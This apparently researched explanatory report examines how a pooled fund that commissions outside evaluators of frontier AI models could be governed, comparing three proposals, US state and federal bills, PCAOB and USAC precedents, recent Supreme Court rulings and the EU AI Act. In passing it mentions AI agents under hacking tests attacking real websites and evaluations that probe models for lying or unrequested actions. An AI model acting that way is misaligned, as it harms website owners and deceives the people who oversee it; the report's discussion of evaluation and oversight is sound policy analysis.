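# How a pooled fund that commissions AI evaluators would be governed

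## What is a pooled evaluation fund, and who has proposed one?

A pooled evaluation fund collects contributions from several artificial intelligence (AI) developers and commissions evaluations of their models. The evaluators are outside organisations that test a model or examine a developer's safety practices. The fund chooses them, assigns them to developers and pays them, so that no developer hires its own evaluator. Most versions concern frontier developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Researchers and policy analysts published three substantial designs between July 2025 and November 2026, but no such fund has been set up so far.

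Interest in the idea grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked business and government websites. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and OpenAI named the first four in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In late September six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, how much access they would get or who they would report to.

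### What evaluators do, and where their money comes from

An evaluator typically gives a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses. Some evaluations measure capability, such as how much a model could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others test for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for, and some examine the developer's safety procedures. A developer can respond to the results by adding safeguards, disclosing the problem or delaying a release. Evaluations have limits regardless of how they are funded. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test.

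Only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed private verification of AI. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Some of these organisations depend on contracts with developers for their income. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic pays for Accenture's contribution directly and justified this by the urgency of the task, but said that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic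 picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools in other companies under a separate business relationship.

METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their products. It has disclosed that this benefit and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Free access need not be a favour, however. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks are expected to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). An evaluator's independence depends on whether the developer can withdraw that access after an unwelcome report.

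Donors and investors supply much of the rest. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round the same month. A year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) had argued in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that philanthropic support was unpredictable and too small for a field that needs to grow. METR's fundraising weakens the claim that this support is too small, at least for the most prominent evaluator, but doesn't show that it is predictable.

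Governments also test models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security risks (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

### Why the developer-pays model creates a conflict of interest

In the developer-pays model, the company under examination selects the evaluator and pays it directly. The evaluator then needs the developer's goodwill for its next contract and for access to the next model. It can lose both by writing a harsh report, even if nobody at the developer threatens it. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

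The standard warnings come from finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the securities they were selling. If one agency refused a bank the top rating, the bank could go to another, and securities built on risky mortgages ended up with top ratings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, expect the same from AI developers who can shop around for an evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie instead cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books and ignored signs of fraud.

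These two failures had different causes, and a pooled fund addresses one better than the other. The rating agencies competed for customers who could take their business elsewhere, and a fund ends that competition because developers no longer choose their evaluators. Andersen depended on consulting fees from one lucrative audit client, and it would have kept those fees even if a fund had chosen and paid it for the audit. A fund would therefore also need a rule against evaluators selling other services to the developers they evaluate. Critics could raise the same concern about Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic.

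The evidence from AI is thinner than that from finance and consists mostly of evaluators' own statements about their incentives, including the remarks that Bauer-Kahan repeated second-hand. Koivula and Tlaie cite empirical work on financial auditing showing that such incentives systematically biased findings towards management, and they infer that AI evaluators would respond in the same way. The inference is reasonable, given how few customers an AI evaluator has.

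Money is also only part of developers' power over evaluators. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to examine the Astra model before its release, but SecureBio received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, describes at least 20 business days as often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If a fund had paid SecureBio, that alone would not have given it the fifth day.

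Who chooses the evaluator and who pays are separate questions, and a reform can change one without changing the other. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay for the review. Anthropic's public statements are compatible with the opposite arrangement, in which the developer chooses and a common pool pays. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic asks each frontier developer to "engage at least one qualified independent evaluator" and asks governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* traced the company's preference for pooled or state money to its policy framework of June 2026. If a pool paid but developers kept the choice, evaluators would still compete to please developers.

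In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter that set minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. Frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. A flat fee from the developer would meet these conditions. A pooled evaluation fund goes further because the fund, rather than the developer, chooses and pays the evaluator. Researchers made a similar change for pollution auditors in a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

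### From contribution to published report

In an invented example, a fund collects $60 million a year through a levy, which is a compulsory contribution set by law. Five developers must contribute and are called levy payers. The fund has a board of 13 and commissions work from eight evaluators. All of these numbers are fictitious. On average, each levy payer contributes $12 million a year and each evaluator receives $7.5 million, before any overheads. The budget is modest by current standards. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $200 million a year with Accenture, if it spreads the money evenly.

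A pooled fund needs a rule for who contributes and how much. Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05 per cent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, because the top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion when they wrote. Those spending figures appear to cover whole companies, but the rate applies only to spending on general-purpose AI, so someone would have to decide how much of a data centre counts. A formula tied to spending also makes contributions very unequal. At the two ends of their range, one company would pay $50 million and another $9.5 million. Those two payments would almost fill the example fund, and the larger company would provide 84 per cent of the combined amount. Kalkar and colleagues would instead base the fee on the expected workload, which depends on how many model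 families a developer has, how often it changes them, what access the evaluators need and how complex the assessment is.

The fund then has to collect the money, which requires a plan for companies that pay late, refuse to pay or go bankrupt. In the example fund, losing one average levy payer cuts the budget by a fifth. Kalkar and colleagues want a statute that requires payment in advance, allows legal enforcement against those who do not pay and provides for a reserve. They also want rules for refunds, unused balances and insolvency to be in place beforehand.

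Once it has the money, the fund must divide it. Kalkar and colleagues propose five accounts:

- core verification, meaning the ordinary evaluations;
- a protected reserve for replication, retesting and responses to incidents;
- grants for shared methods and for new evaluators;
- public reporting of aggregate findings;
- administration and oversight.

The proposal includes no percentages for dividing money between first evaluations and the reserve, though a dollar in the reserve cannot pay for a first evaluation. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto spending from the reserve. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and the fees, just as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, supervises the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies and is funded by compulsory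 fees.

Suppose that one of the five levy payers, Developer A, plans to release a new model. Someone must decide whether the model needs an outside evaluation and what question the evaluation should answer. Kalkar and colleagues propose that legislators define the risks and uses that call for independent evaluation, and that standards bodies define the criteria, so that evaluators do not set their own agenda. Under these general rules, the fund would still have to decide, for example, whether to spend its next $2 million on testing Developer A's model for hacking ability or on reviewing Developer B's safeguards.

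Someone must also decide which organisations are eligible to evaluate and which of them gets this job. Kalkar and colleagues give the first decision to a designation and oversight body and the second to a fund administrator, who would work with an independently selected allocation committee. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan that states the question, the version of the model, the methods and the evidence they need. The fund would compare costs only among bids that meet the technical and security requirements. Developer A could object that an evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but it could not choose the evaluator.

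The evaluator is hired by the fund but still depends on Developer A for the model, the logs and the staff it wants to interview. Kalkar and colleagues assign disputes over access to an arbitration authority whose decisions bind both sides. If information is still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, which prevents a developer from getting a clean result by withholding material.

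The fund decides whether to release each payment as the work proceeds. In the same proposal, payments follow milestones, such as the end of data collection and the delivery of the final assessment. The fund administrator checks only whether certified people did the work and followed the approved plan. It never sees the findings, because Kalkar and colleagues fear that knowing them could threaten its impartiality. The designation body separately checks the quality of the work through periodic reviews, which can affect later assignments.

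The last decision, at publication, is who may read what. Developer A and the oversight body would receive the full report, as would a regulator or court if the findings call for corrective action. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. Developer A could contest the findings but not suppress them, and unresolved disputes would stay visible in the record. The more Developer A can classify as confidential, the less informative the public statement will be, and Kalkar and colleagues find no consensus on how much that should be.

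### The main designs compared

These proposals build on an earlier idea, that independent evaluations cannot deliver accountability without supporting institutions. Kalkar and colleagues credit this point to Raji and colleagues (2022). The three designs differ in where they would find those institutions.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund started by industry. Their model is the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection, which began when more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, would convene the fund's founding members and provide the first money, for example by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. An independent non-profit would then run the fund with input from companies and civil society, which would also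 help with the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool resources. The fund would select and pay the evaluators, rotate those who work with a single developer after a set period, and maintain a protected channel for reporting interference.

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit private auditors, fund them through an opt-in industry fee and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning them to audits. They prefer this to direct testing by a federal agency because, in their view, recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence and expertise of federal agencies. However, a federal clearinghouse could also face partisan pressure unless its statute shields it.

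Kalkar and colleagues propose the strictest separation between the companies and the fund. Contributions would be compulsory, and neither companies nor evaluators would have any role in governing the fund administrator, although both could offer technical input when the fund asks for bids. The administrator would sit under the body that designates evaluators but have its own governance. The proposal is also broader than the others. As the market grows, companies that only use AI tools would contribute too, and evaluators would examine those tools in the workplaces, schools and public services that adopt them. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that several of the bodies their plan relies on do not exist yet.

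| Proposal | Who runs the fund | Who chooses the evaluator | Is payment compulsory? | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assessment Fund, Koivula and Tlaie, July 2025 | An independent non-profit, with input from industry and civil society | The fund | No; companies agree to pool money, with 0.05% of AI capital spending as a possible rate | Who appoints the non-profit's leaders; what follows if a company stops paying |
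| Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, Federation of American Scientists, September 2026 | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, as neutral intermediary | No; the fee is opt-in | Which developers would join; how to protect a federal body from partisan pressure |
| Mandatory pooled fund, Kalkar and colleagues, November 2026 | A fund administrator with separate governance, under the designation and oversight body | The administrator, with an independent allocation committee | Yes, by statute | Who appoints the administrator and the committee; the level of the fees; the division among the five accounts |

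All three designs give the choice of evaluator to someone other than the developer. They differ mainly in whether developers must take part. A voluntary fund can start without a new law, and the companies that join have at least agreed to be examined. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes.

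But a company that stays out of a voluntary fund saves the contribution and escapes the scrutiny, so the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to decline. Those who join can also leave. Kalkar and colleagues cite Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about user content. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, but the board still relies wholly on Meta to top up the trust. The trust protected the money already paid in but could not guarantee further payments. For a fund that must deliver unwelcome reports about the companies that finance it, the risk that they will decline to join or stop paying is more serious than O'Shaughnessy's objection. That objection concerns how willingly a developer cooperates, and careful rules on access could partly address it.

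### Who hires the evaluator under US law

American legislators have moved quickly on evaluation but have mostly kept the model in which developers pay their evaluators. They favour the independent verification organisation (IVO), an evaluator that a government designates or licenses to verify AI systems. Fathom, the main advocate of IVOs, describes a version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* in which the government sets safety outcomes, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and more legal clarity. AI Frontiers' August 2026 essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* observed that under the leading IVO measures, including California's and Connecticut's, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them.

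Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency designates IVOs that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers are not required to obtain an evaluation, and those that want one choose and pay the IVO themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, although the AI Frontiers essay reported that it had failed. He also signed AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors, and asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

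Illinois went further in requiring outside examination with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual third-party audit of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law does not specify an authority to designate them. The developer therefore seems to choose and pay the auditor. This may conflict with the independence requirement, depending on whether "financially independent" rules out an audit fee from the developer or only other ties, such as shares and consulting contracts.

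In May 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets its Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. The pilot is part of a broad AI law, which Kalkar and colleagues list as HB 5222 and the Federation of American Scientists memo appears to cite as Senate Bill 5. Participation is voluntary, and the developer selects and pays the IVO. A developer that passes can use the verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives it a further reason to look for a lenient IVO.

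Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require the largest frontier developers to retain IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce, undergo an assessment every six months and let the IVOs report to federal overseers. Evaluation would be compulsory, but the developer would still hire the IVO. OpenAI has told one of the sponsors that it supports the IVO provision. In September Representative Ted Lieu, co-chair of the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill, but it had not become law by October 2026.

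Supporters of these measures rely on the licence to keep verifiers honest. Freedman, whose organisation helped to draft the federal bill, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence gives evaluators something to lose, but the rating agencies whose ratings proved unreliable in 2008 also had official designation and still competed for business by being lenient.

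### Compulsory insurance as the main rival

The AI Frontiers essay agrees that evaluators have a conflict of interest when developers pay them, but it proposes compulsory liability insurance as the remedy. Developers would have to buy cover for the harm their models might cause. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims, so it would want an accurate assessment before setting a price. A pooled fund instead tries to make the evaluator's income independent of the result.

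A post from the Institute for Law & AI uses fire as an example to make the case. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has too little reason to pay for their benefit. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood captures much of that benefit, so it will invest in fire resistance. Trout (2024) proposes a related scheme for AI, in which developers would have to pay a risk-priced fee for each training run above a certain threshold of computing power. The fee would rise with the computing power used.

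However, insurers may be unable to price risks they cannot observe. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes carriers that do not know which models their customers run, how the customers govern them or whether the customers have the controls they claim. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never produced the means of verification that underwriters needed to hold down risk. Those observations concern businesses that use AI, and an insurer with only a handful of frontier developers as customers could demand more information from each. Even then, the insurer would have little financial reason to study disasters far larger than the policy limit, because it pays nothing above that limit. The Illinois law and the federal bill concentrate on disasters of that size.

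Insurance and a fund can also work together. Koivula and Tlaie want insurers to offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible third-party evaluation, backed by liability laws that assign responsibility for harm. An insurer that offers such a discount needs evaluations it can trust, but an evaluator hired by the developer has a conflict of interest.

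## What legal form could the fund take, and who would oversee it?

A pooled evaluation fund needs a legal entity that can collect money and sign contracts with evaluators. This entity could be a unit inside a regulator, a statutory body at arm's length from ministers, a private non-profit under a regulator's supervision, or an industry association. The choice determines who can replace the fund's leaders, cut its budget or close it, and whether developers can refuse to pay.

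### Four possible forms

| Form | Who appoints and removes its heads | Who approves its budget | Can it compel payment and cooperation? | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a regulator | The regulator's leaders | The regulator | Yes, through the regulator's own powers | The legislature, or the regulator if no statute requires the unit |
| Statutory body at arm's length | Usually ministers, for fixed terms; a statute can limit the grounds for removal | A minister, the legislature or the body itself, depending on the statute | Yes, if the statute grants those powers | The legislature |
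| Private non-profit under a regulator | The regulator, sometimes from a list of nominees | The regulator | Yes, if a statute requires payment and the regulator enforces it | The legislature, or the regulator if the statute does not name the non-profit |
| Industry association | Member companies | Member companies | Only from members, under contract | Member companies |

A unit inside a regulator would have strong powers but little independence. It could demand money and documents on the regulator's authority, but its head would report to the regulator's leaders. If those leaders wanted to avoid a conflict with a developer, the unit would have no board of its own to resist them.

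Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes close to the arm's-length form, although it is a company. The Treasury appoints its chair and chief executive but can remove them only on limited grounds, such as incapacity or serious misconduct. Its income comes from fees on the firms it regulates. Parliament granted the authority's powers and can withdraw them.

A private non-profit can pay more than the civil service, which matters because developers compete for the same staff. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body supervising evaluators may need protection from political shifts and government salary caps. They cite ABET, a non-profit that accredits engineering degrees, as evidence that such a body can succeed outside government. However, universities seek ABET's accreditation voluntarily, whereas the fund's levy would be compulsory.

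An industry association is the easiest form to set up, and Koivula and Tlaie's fund would start with one and later move to an independent non-profit. But a member that disliked a report could vote against the association's leaders or leave. An association also cannot make companies that never joined pay, so a compulsory fund needs legislation. The United States already has two private non-profits that are funded by compulsory contributions and supervised by a regulator.

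### The PCAOB and its regulator

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board sets auditing standards and registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. Public companies and securities brokers pay for it through a compulsory fee. The companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the PCAOB is a precedent for a fund's governance and levy but not for its power to assign evaluators.

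The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose budget and standards need SEC approval (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Staff Preparing in Case PCAOB Is Eliminated*). The SEC's control extends to technical detail. In November 2026 it gave final approval to amendments to a quality control standard, only six weeks before the standard was due to take effect (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

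Under the original law, the SEC could remove board members only for good cause. A small Nevada accounting firm that the board had inspected and an advocacy group, the Free Enterprise Fund, challenged this restriction. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled for them on this point by five votes to four. The justices assumed that the President could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause, which meant that board members had two layers of protection from him. The majority held that this left him unable to supervise officials who were enforcing federal law.

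The Court struck down the board members' protection from dismissal but left the rest of the board's structure in place, so the SEC can now dismiss members without giving a reason. The board's status as a private corporation did not matter, because both sides accepted that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. A private evaluation fund with similar powers would probably be treated the same way.

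Congress has since considered abolishing the board. In 2025 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30–22 along party lines to fold it into the SEC as part of a budget package, according to CFO Brew's *House Republicans advance measure to eliminate PCAOB* (2025). The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, complained to senators that the claimed federal budget saving was a "contrivance". The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on what a budget bill may contain, halted that attempt.

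A new bill followed in June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Ann Wagner's *Section-by-Section*, it would close the PCAOB, a supervised non-profit, two years after enactment and move its work to an office inside the SEC. The SEC's chief accountant would run the office and the SEC would set its budget, while companies would still pay the fee. The same committee approved the bill 28 to 23, and it reached the House calendar in September, according to FastDemocracy's *SEC Reform and Restructuring Act* (2026).

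The board changed a great deal even without a new law. In December 2025 its members voted unanimously to cut its budget and their own pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The SEC approved the cuts in January. Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026) reports that the budget fell by 9.4 per cent to $362.1 million, the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' pay by 42 per cent. So the private form did not protect salaries, which are one of its main attractions. A 9.4 per cent cut would take $5.6 million from the example fund, or three quarters of what an average evaluator receives.

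Eight days after approving the budget, the SEC announced a new chair and three other new members of the PCAOB, leaving only one of the board's five members in place. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms that the board inspects (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

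The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, defended close supervision of the budget, arguing that the fee "functions as a tax" and that the board has considerable authority over audit firms. This argument is fair and would apply equally to a fund that makes AI developers pay. But the SEC used ordinary powers over appointments and money, which any supervisor of a fund would probably also have. A developer that wanted a weaker fund could therefore lobby the supervisor instead of persuading Congress to repeal the law.

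### USAC and the constitutional limits on a private fund

The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC) is closer to a pooled fund because it handles the money itself. American telecoms companies must contribute to the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health care providers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the rules. USAC, a private non-profit, calculates the contribution rates, collects the money and pays it out, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

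Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that under this scheme Congress had handed its power to tax to the FCC, which had then passed it to a private company. A federal appeals court held that the combination was unconstitutional, even if neither step was by itself. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*.

Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion applied the long-standing test that Congress may delegate a power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. The FCC had argued that the statute specifies who must contribute, what the money is for and six principles to guide the support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. The FCC may also collect only what is "sufficient" for the programmes, and Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation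 Challenge* (2025) identifies this limit as important to the majority.

USAC's role survived because the FCC stayed in charge. The FCC appoints USAC's directors, approves its budget and can change the contribution rate before it takes effect. Anyone who disputes a USAC decision can ask the FCC to review it from scratch. USAC may not make policy or interpret unclear rules.

An AI statute could copy these features. Congress would name the developers that must pay, define the evaluations the money can buy and limit the levy to the cost of those evaluations. A federal agency would approve the fees each year and could overturn the fund's decisions.

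The proposal by Kalkar and colleagues meets only some of these conditions. A publicly accountable body would approve the budget and fees, but the designation and oversight body above the fund administrator could be private. If no agency could overturn the administrator's decisions, opponents of the levy would have a stronger case than Consumers' Research had, although the Court did not say how much supervision is enough.

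The companies that pay have seats on USAC's board, but not a majority. The FCC's rules reserve nine seats, just under half, for telephone, wireless, cable and internet companies. Most of the other seats go to schools, libraries, rural health care providers, low-income consumers, tribal communities, state regulators and state consumer advocates. These groups nominate candidates, and the FCC's chair selects the members.

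This division would be riskier in an evaluation fund. USAC's directors mostly carry out detailed rules that the FCC has written, while an evaluation fund's directors would have to judge which evaluator is best for a job and which risk matters most. That would give directors with an interest in the outcome more opportunity to act on it. The schools and libraries on USAC's board benefit from its spending, as evaluators would if they sat on the fund's board.

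### Why *Trump v. Slaughter* weakens a fund's protection

The PCAOB and USAC each depend on a federal regulator, so a President who controls that regulator can influence them. Congress used to limit that control by protecting some regulators from removal without cause. The Supreme Court allowed this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and Congress relied on the ruling when it designed other agencies.

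On 29 June 2026 the Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The case began when President Donald Trump fired the FTC's Democratic members, including Rebecca Slaughter. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that removal protections for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power violate the Constitution's separation of powers. He accepted that some offices lack such power, but his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

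An agency that collects a levy, demands access to models and punishes refusal would almost certainly exercise executive power. If the SEC supervised the fund as it supervises the PCAOB, the President could remove the commissioners and new commissioners could remove the fund's board, in both cases without giving a reason, so fixed terms would offer little protection. A President could use this power to shelter a friendly developer or to make trouble for one he disliked.

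The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes its clearinghouse partly in response to this ruling. It also cites *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A President could replace the head of the clearinghouse but would not employ the private auditors who would carry out the evaluations and write the reports.

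This protects a report's content better than it protects the choice of who writes it. A clearinghouse under political pressure could refuse to accredit a critical auditor or give it only unimportant work. A clause limiting the President's power to dismiss the clearinghouse's head would probably be unconstitutional under *Slaughter*. Congress could instead limit the head's discretion, for example by setting the budget formula in law and requiring the clearinghouse to assign work by a published rule and explain every exception.

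The ruling also leaves Congress free to create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to the majority opinion quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A fund attached to Congress could perhaps commission evaluations and report to legislators, but it could not enforce the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom it can remove. An executive agency would still have to collect the levy and compel developers to cooperate.

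### The European route

The European Union has given a regulator the power to commission evaluations. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Its AI Office can do the work, or the Commission can appoint independent experts. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

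The Commission also draws on a scientific panel of independent experts, whom it selects. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. The alert can lead to an evaluation, which the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out.

Article 92 takes the choice of evaluator away from the developer without creating a pooled fund. There is no levy, so evaluations compete with other work for public money. The article also doesn't guarantee that every important model gets an outside evaluation, because the Commission decides case by case. If the Commission declined to order an evaluation to avoid a trade dispute with the United States, the panel could issue a warning but could not order a test itself. However, no single national government can dismiss a commissioner, so the Commission has more protection from national governments than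 an American agency now has from the President.

### Checks on the fund itself

A fund that developers cannot leave could waste their money or treat them unfairly. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent auditor examine the fund's accounts every year and that the results be public. These audits would show whether the money reached the evaluators, but not whether the fund chose suitable ones. To judge the choices, outsiders would need to see each assignment, the reasons for it, any objections, and any conflicts of interest that committee members declared. Sensitive details of the tests could stay confidential.

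A periodic review could look for patterns that are not visible in any single decision. Reviewers might find that one developer always gets the same evaluator, or that evaluators receive less work after writing a critical report. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could do this review. It would be a better choice than the agency that approves the fund's budget, because that agency would be reviewing its own supervision of the fund.

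Developers also need a way to correct mistakes. An evaluator might have a financial interest in a competitor or misunderstand how a model works. But a developer can use an appeal to delay an unwelcome result, and the PCAOB has had this problem. The law requires it to keep its investigations confidential until a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, observed that accounting firms try to "slow roll" cases so that the public learns of them only years later, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

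Delay would be even more useful to an AI developer. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, according to figures that Kalkar and colleagues cite, so a model could be superseded before a three-month dispute about it ends.

Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a developer could challenge a finding as well as an assignment. A panel of one or more evaluators who had no part in the original work would review the disputed finding, and the fund would pay them from its protected reserve. However, the fund administrator would select this panel as well as the original evaluator, and might be reluctant to pick people who would expose a bad first choice. The supervising regulator could select the panel instead.

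The proposal sets no time limit for either kind of challenge. For disputes over access, it cites the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large online platforms to share data with approved researchers. A platform has 15 days to request changes to a demand for data, and the national regulator has another 15 days to decide. Those 30 days would be longer than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary for an entire evaluation.

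A fund would need a faster procedure for assignments. In the example fund, Developer A might have three business days to object, and an independent reviewer three more to decide. The evaluator could prepare its tests during that time without seeing confidential material, and a substitute chosen in advance could take over if the objection succeeded. The evaluation period would begin only when the evaluator got access, so an objection could not shorten it. If the law also prohibited release before the evaluation was complete, a weak objection would delay Developer A's own release. Without that rule, Developer A could release the model while the dispute continued.

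Disputes about findings can wait until after publication. The fund could publish the evaluator's statement on schedule with the developer's reply, and correct the statement if the panel disagreed with it. Similarly, under European law, a lawsuit against a Commission decision does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it. The exception would be details that could help someone carry out an attack, which a reviewer would have to check before publication.

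## Who should sit on the board, and who should appoint them?

The board of a pooled evaluation fund would approve the fund's budget, decide what to test and adopt the rules for choosing evaluators. In the example fund, the board has 13 members: three from regulators, three from civil society groups, three from the levy payers and four scientists. The evaluators have no seats, although they also know the work well and have a stake in it. Any of these five groups could advise the board. Whether a group should also vote depends on what it stands to gain from the board's decisions.

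### Regulators and scientists

Regulators would be among the main users of the fund's reports, and they know what evidence they would need before ordering a developer to change or delay a model. Some also have access to threat intelligence that they cannot discuss publicly. A board that gave regulators no vote might commission evaluations that no authority could act on.

But a regulator that had accepted a developer's safeguards would be embarrassed if a later evaluation found them useless, so it might vote against commissioning one. If the agency that supervises the fund had a seat, it would vote on decisions that it later had to review. In the United States, three federal regulators might also vote the same way, because *Trump v. Slaughter* allows the President to dismiss the heads of their agencies.

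These problems would be smaller if the supervising agency had no seat and the three regulators came from different governments. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a planned American standards body should reserve seats for allied governments. They expect that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body. A foreign regulator would not owe its position to the President, but American security officials might share less information with a board that included one.

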